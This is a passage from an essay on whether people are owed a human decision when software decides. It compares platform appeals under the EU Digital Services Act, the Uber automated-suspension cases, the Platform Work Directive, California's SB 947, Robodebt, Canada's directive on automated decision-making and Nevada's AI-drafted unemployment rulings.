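Missing material is a particular problem when a platform has suspended the whole account. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. More than 5,000 of the eligible ones concerned suspended accounts. For each of these, the centre asks the platform for the last post it had moderated on that account. By the end of March 2026, the centre had received the material and used it to decide fewer than 150 of these disputes, according to Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026).

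So the Lyon user has a reasonable chance of getting an independent opinion on her picture but a poor chance of getting one on her account, which she probably cares about more. Even a favourable opinion may change nothing. Three campaign groups had reported harmful posts, and in most of the cases where the centre agreed with them, the posts were still online.

Hughes has an interest in the matter, since the centre's work depends on platforms taking part. But *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also says the system is limited by how far platforms take part and share information. Two of them, however, work for User Rights, another dispute body. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Appeals Centre Europe had criticised YouTube in particular. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now negotiating recommended standards, and Hughes hopes these will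 cover what a platform must hand over.

She could also complain to a regulator. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which enforces the act and certifies dispute bodies. It received 2,000 complaints under the act in 2025 (MLex, *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025*). A regulator can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, which gives the platform a strong incentive to fix a faulty appeals system, but the regulator mainly polices the system rather than ruling on individual accounts.

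The remaining option is to sue, and court rulings are binding. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X after it secretly made his account harder to find in October 2023. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had failed to give him proper reasons under the Digital Services Act. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision with significant effects on him, partly because he used the account professionally. The July ruling came nine months after the restriction, which is quick for a court, but few people would sue over a social media account.

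### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta offered users an outside review before any law required it. The Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020 and now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta pays for it through a trust, which is meant to keep the company from cutting off funding over rulings it dislikes. A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can apply, and Meta can also refer cases. The board judges them by Meta's own policies and values and by international human rights standards.

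The Oversight Board's decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law, and Meta has seven days to comply. The board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In the breast cancer case, Meta restored the picture after the board agreed to review its removal, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway in January 2021. It recommended that Meta tell users when software has enforced a rule against them, and let them appeal to a human when software has removed their post for nudity.

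The board chooses which cases to hear, and it hears very few. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals. It published 20 decisions that year, overturning Meta in 14. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and published 53 decisions. At that rate, an applicant's chance of a ruling is about one in 7,500. A typical case takes up to 90 days after the board selects it.

The board was also designed to rule on posts rather than accounts. Its most famous case concerned Donald Trump's account, but Meta had referred it to the board. In May 2021 the board accepted that Facebook had been right to suspend Trump after the attack on the U.S. Capitol, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. Meta then changed the suspension to two years.

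A European dispute body has to deal with any eligible case the Lyon user brings, but Meta can ignore the result. The board can order Meta to restore her picture, but it is extremely unlikely to hear her case. The board's wider influence comes from recommendations that affect people who never applied to it, and Meta decides which of these to adopt.

### The drivers Uber blocked

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL. It eventually represented 171 drivers. Uber had locked some of them out of the app without warning, which put them out of work. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the investigation.

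The case led to three fines. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists one of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million in July 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU. The third was for the automated decisions themselves. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

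The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts without any human involvement. The software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about how this worked. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped both violations.

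Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

Uber disputes part of this account and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that software never permanently removed a driver on its own. The authority maintains that software sometimes did, when a driver's ratings were low. Uber's internal records should be able to settle this factual disagreement.

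Uber's argument that the suspensions were brief is more interesting, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with serious effects. An Amsterdam district court accepted a similar argument in 2021, finding that a temporary automated block had no lasting effect on the driver. The Dutch authority disagrees. A two-hour block on a quiet Tuesday is a nuisance, but one from Friday evening to Monday may cost a driver much of the week's income, and drivers who are locked out do not know how long the block will last. If the courts accept Uber's argument, they will need to decide how long a suspension must last to count as serious.

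Uber also considers the fine disproportionate. It says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which works out to more than €6.5 million per driver. But the figure of 126 covers only one year out of five and excludes everyone the software suspected of fraud. Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe around that time, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. The authority has not published how many of them the software blocked, so outsiders can't easily judge proportionality by the number of victims. The law instead caps the fine at 4 percent of worldwide turnover, and Rijo calculates that this fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's turnover for 2025.

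None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver whom Uber blocked in 2018 has already waited eight years, and the appeal could add several more.

### When the human is only a formality

The Dutch authority's case was relatively easy in one respect because it found no human involvement. The ruling on Uber's appeal may therefore not help a driver whose suspension an employee approved without much thought. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with that problem in April 2023.

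Drivers in Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber replied that members of a specialist risk team in Kraków had reviewed the software's findings and made the decisions. The district court believed Uber in 2021 and held that Article 22 did not apply. The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before dismissing them. The judges considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so the decisions legally counted as solely automated.

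It is sensible to put the burden of proof on Uber, because the company can find out and prove how long the person in Kraków spent on the file, which a driver can't know. The ruling requires the company to show only that a person exercised some real judgment, not that the judgment was right or met any particular standard of care.

The drivers won a right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions, but that right did not entitle them to get their accounts back. Uber was slow to provide the information, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court held that the company owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

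### A human must take the decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 avoids much of this dispute. Article 10 requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent, and the person does not have to show that the effect was serious. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because most companies in the industry insist that their workers are self-employed.

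The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Without this protection, an employee who often overrules the software may worry about losing her job, which would weaken human review in practice.

Under Article 11, the platform must give the driver written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. He can discuss them with a contact person at the platform and ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. These rights also apply when software only supported the decision, so the platform can't avoid them by involving a human.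 Data protection authorities enforce the rules and can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR.

Requiring a human decision can delay urgent suspensions. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk, software could block the account in a second, whereas the directive requires a person to do it. A company as large as Uber can pay people to work at night, but this would be a heavier burden for a small delivery platform, and someone could be hurt if a serious case waited a few hours. A narrow exception for very short emergency suspensions, followed soon by a human decision, might have been safer. However, Uber also describes its automated suspensions as temporary, which suggests that companies could easily apply such an exception too broadly.

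Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline faces the problem of horizontal effect. In Defrenne, the Court of Justice held that a treaty article on equal pay binds private employers, but it has never allowed people to rely on a directive in the same way against a private company. Until the national law is in place, the driver can still rely on Article 22 and can ask a judge to interpret existing law in line with the directive.

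### California's second attempt

California's legislature has passed two bills on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025 and signed the second, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described it as potentially the first such law in the country.

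Newsom's main complaint about SB 7, as the National Law Review quotes it, was that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The bill would have required employers to warn workers 30 days before using a new system to help make decisions about pay, schedules, tasks or discipline, and to keep a list of every such system, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). Newsom also objected that the state's forthcoming privacy rules already covered some of the same issues, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

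SB 947 keeps the central rule but drops the advance warning. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the employer acts on a corroborated result, it must tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision and that a human confirmed it. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

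SB 947 is tougher than the vetoed bill, SB 7, in two respects. SB 7 would have required a reviewer to look at the result and gather other relevant information, but it had no rule for what should happen if the reviewer disagreed. SB 947 also shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a regulator shows in court that the employer used software for such a decision. The employer must then prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the software.

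The statute's weak point is the word "corroborate", because it lets a supervisor check a recommendation against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse in Fresno measures how long each worker's scanner is idle, and its software recommends dismissing a woman for 50 idle minutes. The scanner log will confirm the 50 minutes, but it won't show that a conveyor belt had broken down. A good supervisor would ask about the conveyor, but the statute only suggests other sources, such as witness interviews, without requiring any of them. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers, which is a fair description of the minimum the law allows.

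The legislature also removed workers' right to sue for damages. An early version of the bill included it, but a later one left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The penalty is $500 per violation. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties.

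The most important change for drivers came late, when protection narrowed from "workers" in SB 7 to "employees" in SB 947. SB 7 expressly included independent contractors and covered account deactivation as well as dismissal. It would also have stopped companies from using customer ratings as the main input for such decisions, one of the practices at issue in the Uber case. SB 947 has no such limit, and amendments removed "deactivation" from its main rules, though the word remains, apparently by oversight, in the clause on proof. The statute defines employment broadly, as engaging someone or permitting them to work, and a driver's lawyer might try to rely on that definition. The attempt would probably fail, because Proposition 22, which California's voters approved in 2020, treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors.

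Those drivers have some other options. Proposition 22 itself requires companies to offer an appeals process to drivers whose contracts they terminate, but it doesn't require a human to decide the appeal. The opt-out in the state's privacy rules covers decisions to suspend or terminate independent contractors, though a business can offer an appeal to a human instead. Drivers have also been able to organise and bargain collectively since January 2026, according to Brightmine's *California Permits Organizing Rights for Gig Drivers*, so they could try to negotiate for what SB 947 doesn't give them.

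### What the user and the driver can each get

| Person | What they can demand | From whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in the EU | Reasons for the removal or suspension | The platform | By the time the restriction starts |
| User in the EU | A complaint decision that is not solely automated | The platform | No fixed deadline |
| User in the EU | An independent decision, which does not bind the platform | A certified dispute body | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases |
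| User of Facebook, Instagram or Threads | A binding decision on a post, if the board selects the case | The Oversight Board | Usually within 90 days of selection |
| Driver in an EU country that has adopted the directive | A human decision | The platform | Before the suspension |
| Driver in an EU country that has adopted the directive | Written reasons, then a reply to a request for review | The platform | Reasons by the day of the suspension; a reply within two weeks |
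| Employee in California, from July 2027 | Human corroboration if the employer relied primarily on software | The employer | Before the employer uses the result |
| Driver in California, from January 2027 | An opt-out or an appeal to a human, under the privacy rules | The platform | Before the decision for an opt-out; afterwards for an appeal |

In the EU, a driver for a platform like Uber is entitled to human involvement earlier than a social media user is, and to an answer by a firm deadline. Much of the difference comes from the volume of decisions. If a person had to approve each of TikTok's 1.8 million automated removals a day, the company would need an enormous staff or would have to leave violent videos online while they awaited review. Uber blocks far fewer people, and each of them could lose work.

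That reasoning is less convincing for suspended accounts, which are rarer than removed posts and usually matter more to the people who lose them. A potter in Lyon who sells through Instagram may depend on her account as much as a driver depends on Uber. The directive does not help her, because she sells through the platform rather than working for it. She could argue, as Mekić did, that Article 22 of the GDPR applies, but she would have to bring the case herself. Legislators could instead require a human decision before a platform closes any account that provides someone's living. The platform would then need a way to recognise those accounts, and fraudsters would have an incentive to make theirs look like small businesses.

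## What limits apply when a state lets software decide?

The law holds officials to stricter standards than companies. An official needs a legal power for each decision, must use it for the purpose the legislature intended, and often has to give reasons. One reason for the stricter standards is that someone whose disability payments stop can't apply to another government, while a potter who loses her Instagram account can at least try to sell on another site. Another is that a state can seize tax refunds, take children into care and imprison people, which no platform can do.

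In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains how English judges enforce these duties. They check whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within the law and made a decision that a reasonable official could have made, but usually not whether the decision was right. Officials also may not hand their decisions to someone else, or "fetter" their discretion by following a policy so rigidly that they stop considering the individual case.

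A state that lets software decide may breach the rules against unlawful delegation and fettering discretion. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might regard a decision taken by a computer as unlawful delegation. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives an example of fettering, in which an official who could choose among several outcomes adopts a yes-or-no process based on an algorithm's recommendations.

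Proving any of this is harder, because a claimant may need to see the program's code, and English judicial review normally proceeds without disclosure of documents, expert witnesses or cross-examination. Sales expects judges will have to allow more of all three, which will make cases slower and more expensive. English law also has no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or fairness may require them.

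### Weighing the cost of a hearing

In the United States, the hearing that due process requires may come before or after the state takes a benefit away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have an oral hearing before their payments stop. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it refused to extend this requirement to disability benefits. The agency had consulted George Eldridge's doctor and a psychiatrist, told him his disability appeared to have ended, and let him reply in writing. He could have a full hearing after his payments stopped, with back pay if he won. The Court thought this was enough, partly because disability cases turn largely on medical reports and partly because the benefit, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need.

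Courts still use the test from that case. They weigh the person's interest in what the state would take away, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost.

The Court did not turn this into a formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a state's software stops 1,000 people's housing benefit each year, 100 of them by mistake. Each person gets a letter and can appeal in writing, which takes five months. For someone entitled to the benefit, going without it that long does about $3,000 of harm through debts, late fees and a forced move, even if the state later pays the arrears. A claimant argues that an official should have to telephone people before cutting them off. The calls would catch 60 of the 100 mistakes, preventing $180,000 of harm. Calling all 1,000 people at $150 each would cost $150,000,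 so the balance narrowly favours the calls.

Suppose the state improves the software and halves its mistakes to 50. The calls would catch 30 of them and prevent $90,000 of harm, but would still cost $150,000. A court applying the test could reasonably refuse to require them. Better software therefore weakens the claim to human involvement, at least when that claim rests on avoiding errors. The result also depends on how the court values the harm. If wrongly losing the benefit often leads to eviction, $6,000 per mistake might be a fairer figure, and the calls would again be worth making.

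### Technological due process

The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that this kind of calculation is badly suited to software. Finding out why a program made a mistake is expensive, but it only has to be done once and benefits every later case. In the housing example, an expert might charge $200,000 to examine the code, and no court would order that for a claimant who stands to lose $3,000. But if a coding mistake wrongly cuts off 50 such claimants a year for four years, it does $600,000 of harm. The Supreme Court said in *Mathews* that judges should consider the general run of cases, but they still decide what procedure each claimant gets, and nobody would pay for an expert at 1,000 hearings.

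Citron also identifies a problem that individual hearings cannot solve. American administrative law separates making a rule, which the public can comment on, from applying it to a person, who can have a hearing. Programmers blur the two because they often change a rule when they translate it into code. For example, a regulation might let officials excuse a late form for good cause, while the program rejects every form filed after thirty days. The code is then in effect a new rule, made without public debate, and a claimant who had been in hospital may get a letter saying only that the form was late. Agencies may also start to prefer policies that are easy to program over those that need judgment.

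Citron's remedy, which she calls technological due process, moves much of the protection from the hearing to the design and testing of the system. Software should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can cite them in its letter. Hearing officers who rely on a computer's result should explain why. Agencies should test their programs for faults rather than wait for a claimant to prove one. They should also open the code to outsiders and should not automate decisions that require discretion.

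This solves the late-form problem better than a telephone call does, because it corrects the rule for everyone. It works best for software made of written rules, which most agencies used in 2008. An audit trail for a machine learning system can record the input data and the model version, but it may not contain a rule that anyone can read.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, introduced a new rule through a calculation. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the government spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

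Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The government would conclude that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and would demand repayment. She might need payslips from several years earlier to disprove the debt.

In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaging alone was not a legal basis for a debt. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) cites a UN report's count of half a million flawed debt notices. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and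 in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

A human decision would have prevented much of this harm if the official had investigated the discrepancy and looked for payslips before raising a debt, as officials normally did before the scheme. But officials could handle only about 20,000 cases a year that way, and the government wanted many more. An official told to average the income would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Staff did average incomes by hand in the scheme's early stages.

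*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Robodebt as an example of harm from automation without adequate legal control. But the law itself was adequate. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlikely to be lawful, and from 2017 tribunal members set aside averaged debts when people appealed. The department neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped averaging. The right to contest a decision therefore helped the people who used it, but the government could keep using averaging against everyone else.

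### When officials made the decision

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials did examine individual cases. The tax authority pays these benefits in advance and reclaims them from parents who turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, they had no information about why a score was high.

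The Dutch tax authorities also applied an all-or-nothing rule: a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, though the model had not flagged all of them. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority separately found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

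A right to a human decision would have done little for these parents, because human officials demanded the money and judges on the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A requirement that repayments be proportionate to the mistake would have protected the parents much better. Reviewers might also have treated the families the model flagged more fairly if they had known that nationality had raised the score.

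A second Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system that linked tax, benefits, housing, education and other records to find people who might be committing fraud. The government used it in a handful of projects, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state would not disclose the risk model, so the court could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. Nobody established how many people SyRI had harmed, and the law did not require the government to tell people it had flagged them.

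No one lost a benefit because of SyRI until an official had investigated. But the intrusion that the court condemned happened earlier, when the government secretly combined people's records, so a human decision at the end could not have prevented it.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case on sentencing scores, a judge also made the decision. He sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk on COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis did not show that the score had harmed him, since the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

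The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider such scores within limits, but it also required written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. As Langford notes, researchers disagree about whether COMPAS discriminates against Black defendants. The warnings are truthful but hard to use, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high does not know how much to discount it, if at all.

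### Canada's impact levels

Only in Robodebt did software largely replace the official. In the other cases, a law that reserves the final decision for a human would therefore have missed most of the problems, unless it also imposed duties on the system behind the decision. Canada's federal government uses both kinds of rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system's likely impact before using it and to publish the results. The 2023 version sorts systems into four impact levels.

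| Level | Likely impact | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Software | No special approval |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | A human, with specific points for intervention earlier in the process | The department's deputy head |
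| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human, with specific points for intervention earlier in the process | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must test the system for bias and monitor its results. From level II up, it must also explain a refusal to the person affected, and either consult outside experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

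The directive also covers systems that only help an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists scores, recommendations and even summaries of a client's information as examples. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, generally stops applying once a human makes a real contribution to the decision. Canada's immigration department uses automated tools to handle large numbers of applications. In *Drawing the Line*, Bellissimo (2026) criticises the department for treating them as internal aids that need less scrutiny because an officer makes the final decision. Under the guide, having an officer make the final decision does not exempt a tool from the directive.

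Some of the directive's exclusions are awkward. It covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well as collecting tax, so a Canadian version of the Dutch scandal could fall outside it. The guide also excludes software that only performs calculations or applies clear legal criteria, which is sensible for something like a minimum age. This exclusion is better read as not covering a system like Robodebt, because no law told the Australian government to average people's income, but an agency could try to describe such a system as mere calculation.

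Departments also assess their own systems, which gives them a reason to prefer level II to level III. The consequences of breaking the directive are administrative measures within government, and the directive gives the person affected no appeal beyond what the law already provides.

The table gives little detail about what the human must do. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that at levels III and IV people should review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them. Departments would record each override and use the records to find faults. An official's correction in one case could then lead to a repair that helps everyone, which is close to what Citron wanted. The government amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as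 improving transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

### What an official must find out before signing

English law has an older rule about what a decision-maker needs to know. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although its predecessor had agreed to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He could do this only if the council was acting unreasonably, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

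Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that the duty of reasonable inquiry applies when an official relies on AI. The inquiry should cover the system as well as the facts of the case, and should go further the more the official relies on the system. Suppose an official in Leeds refuses a disability payment because software rates the claim as probably false. Under this approach, the authority should know whether anyone has tested the software on similar claims and how often it is wrong. The official need not understand every line of code, but the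 refusal would be hard to defend if nobody at the authority could say whether the ratings were reliable.

The duty would also suit a case like Robodebt, where the decision should have depended on how much someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which an annual total does not show.

But English courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. It is not enough that further questions would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a leading administrative law scholar, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard can work for AI, because once an authority depends heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes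 central.

Craig has the stronger argument when the authority has made some effort to check the software. A council that has read the supplier's brochure and a one-page accuracy report has not obviously acted irrationally, even if an independent test would have revealed serious faults. Parliament may eventually set clearer rules. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, has added automated decisions by public bodies to its programme.

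### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada is a test case for how much an official's signature matters when software also writes the reasons for a decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the state's employment agency was about to introduce a $2.6 million Google system for appeals over unemployment benefits. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion article in the same publication, says that the agency is now using the system and that claimants can't opt out.

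A state employee called a referee still holds the hearing, where both sides give evidence. The software then reviews the evidence and relevant law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must approve the draft before the agency issues it. In tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The agency's director says the agency has fixed these faults.

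The contract requires at least 90 percent of the system's draft rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, although the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At exactly 90 percent, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000.

They are better placed to do so than the Dutch officials were, because they have heard the witnesses themselves. But the expected time savings could discourage careful checking. Writing a ruling without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. With AI, drafting and a review of 10 to 30 minutes would take 15 to 35 minutes in total. The simplest appeals might take longer, so most of the savings would have to come from complicated appeals, where a wrong draft is hardest to spot.

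A mistake the referee misses may also be hard to correct. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) relays experts' warning that a Nevada court reviewing the ruling can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Courts defer in this way largely because the referee heard the evidence and decided whom to believe. That reason disappears if the referee merely accepted the software's account of the facts, but a claimant would struggle to prove that this happened.

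### The case for an automated state

The law professor Cary Coglianese argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that American agencies could go much further than Nevada without breaking existing law. In his view, administrative law exists largely to control officials' discretion, and well-designed software could do that better than rules and supervision, because designers have to state a program's objective precisely and the program won't take bribes or favor friends.

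The usual objection is that nobody can explain a complicated machine learning model. Coglianese replies that an inspector who penalises a company for storing food at the wrong temperature doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. Similarly, an agency could describe a model's purpose, data and general design, and show that it performs at least as well as the officials it replaces. One way to test this would be to have officials and software decide the same randomly chosen cases, then ask a panel of experts to review the ones where they disagreed.

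American judges have often deferred to agencies on technical questions, so Coglianese expects them to accept technical evidence of accuracy. The Supreme Court later told judges, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), to interpret statutes themselves rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading. That makes it riskier for an agency to build a doubtful reading of a statute into software, but the ruling was not about technical evidence.

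Coglianese also thinks that automation would easily satisfy *Mathews*, since it should make fewer errors at lower cost. Human decisions can be very inconsistent. A 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security office found that some granted fewer than 10 percent of disability claims while others granted more than 90 percent. Unless the judges had received very different cases, an applicant's chances depended heavily on who heard the claim. Langford similarly warns against romanticising human administration, which has its own hidden biases and errors.

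This is a strong argument for automation that meets Coglianese's conditions, which include careful testing and fidelity to the statute, both of which Robodebt would have failed. But the agency that wants to save money usually also runs the tests. The thermometer comparison is also incomplete, because a food company that doubts the inspector's reading can check it with its own thermometer, while a benefit claimant can't rerun the government's model. Knowing that the model is right 97 percent of the time doesn't help her show that her case is among the other 3 percent. She needs the facts and reasons used in her own case, and someone who can act on her response.

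Pasquale goes further, arguing that in many cases a human should do the reasoning as well as sign the result. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person. Elsewhere he draws on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), in which a minister was required to consider people's representations about a site sacred to Aboriginal women, but relied on a summary instead of reading them. The judges held that the minister could have help finding out what the representations said, but had to know their contents and form his own view.

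A Nevada referee who listened to the witnesses and then used software to draft the ruling could well have done enough on that approach, but one who approved a draft without weighing the evidence would not have. Pasquale concedes that American law is less helpful here, because it emphasises the agency's explanation rather than whether an official considered the case, and software can now write the explanation. He also dismisses generative AI as merely predicting the next word, but that is little evidence of whether its rulings are correct. The argument from responsibility is better, because it would still apply if every draft were accurate.

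Coglianese accepts that an automated state could be cold, and that *Mathews* gives almost no weight to whether anyone listens. He would have courts develop a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Agencies would provide people to hear claimants out and help them, while software made the decision. In the housing example, an official would still call the claimant before the benefit stopped but could not keep it from stopping. The call would catch mistakes only if what the official learned could change the result, and then it would be hard to distinguish from the human review that Coglianese does not want courts to require.

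## Is anyone owed a human decision, even if the machine decides better?

If software made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, the most common reason for wanting a human decision would disappear. Some philosophers and lawyers think the state would still owe people a human decision in certain cases. John Tasioulas, the founding director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, takes this view in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He understands the right mainly as a right to have a human make the initial decision, rather than a right to appeal, and he accepts that it cannot cover every decision. He points out that people value trial by jury even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts.

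In a hypothetical case, a prison service lets software decide who gets early release. The software predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend within two years, and it is wrong half as often as the parole board it replaced. It turns down a prisoner named Owen, who objects that no person made the decision.

### Dignity

Owen could complain that the software judged his data instead of him. His complaint assumes that the state must treat each person as an individual and that software can treat him only as a member of a group with similar records. If both assumptions are true, the refusal wronged Owen even if he would have reoffended.

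Aziz Huq traces the duty to treat people as individuals to Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a related idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court held that this would treat people as objects.

The claim about software is much less secure. A parole board member with fifteen minutes for each file also sorts prisoners into types, and software can take into account more of the facts that distinguish Owen from other prisoners. The word "dignity" is also ambiguous. Huq cites a survey that found U.S. Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. The argument is stronger if it is about attention and requires someone to consider who Owen is before keeping him locked up, though a board that skims his file doesn't meet that requirement either.

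### Reciprocity

Automation has become an ideal for many legal scholars, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for an objection to automation that would hold even if the machines were excellent. They expect the usual defence of human judgment, that people can spot disastrous errors machines miss, to weaken as technology improves.

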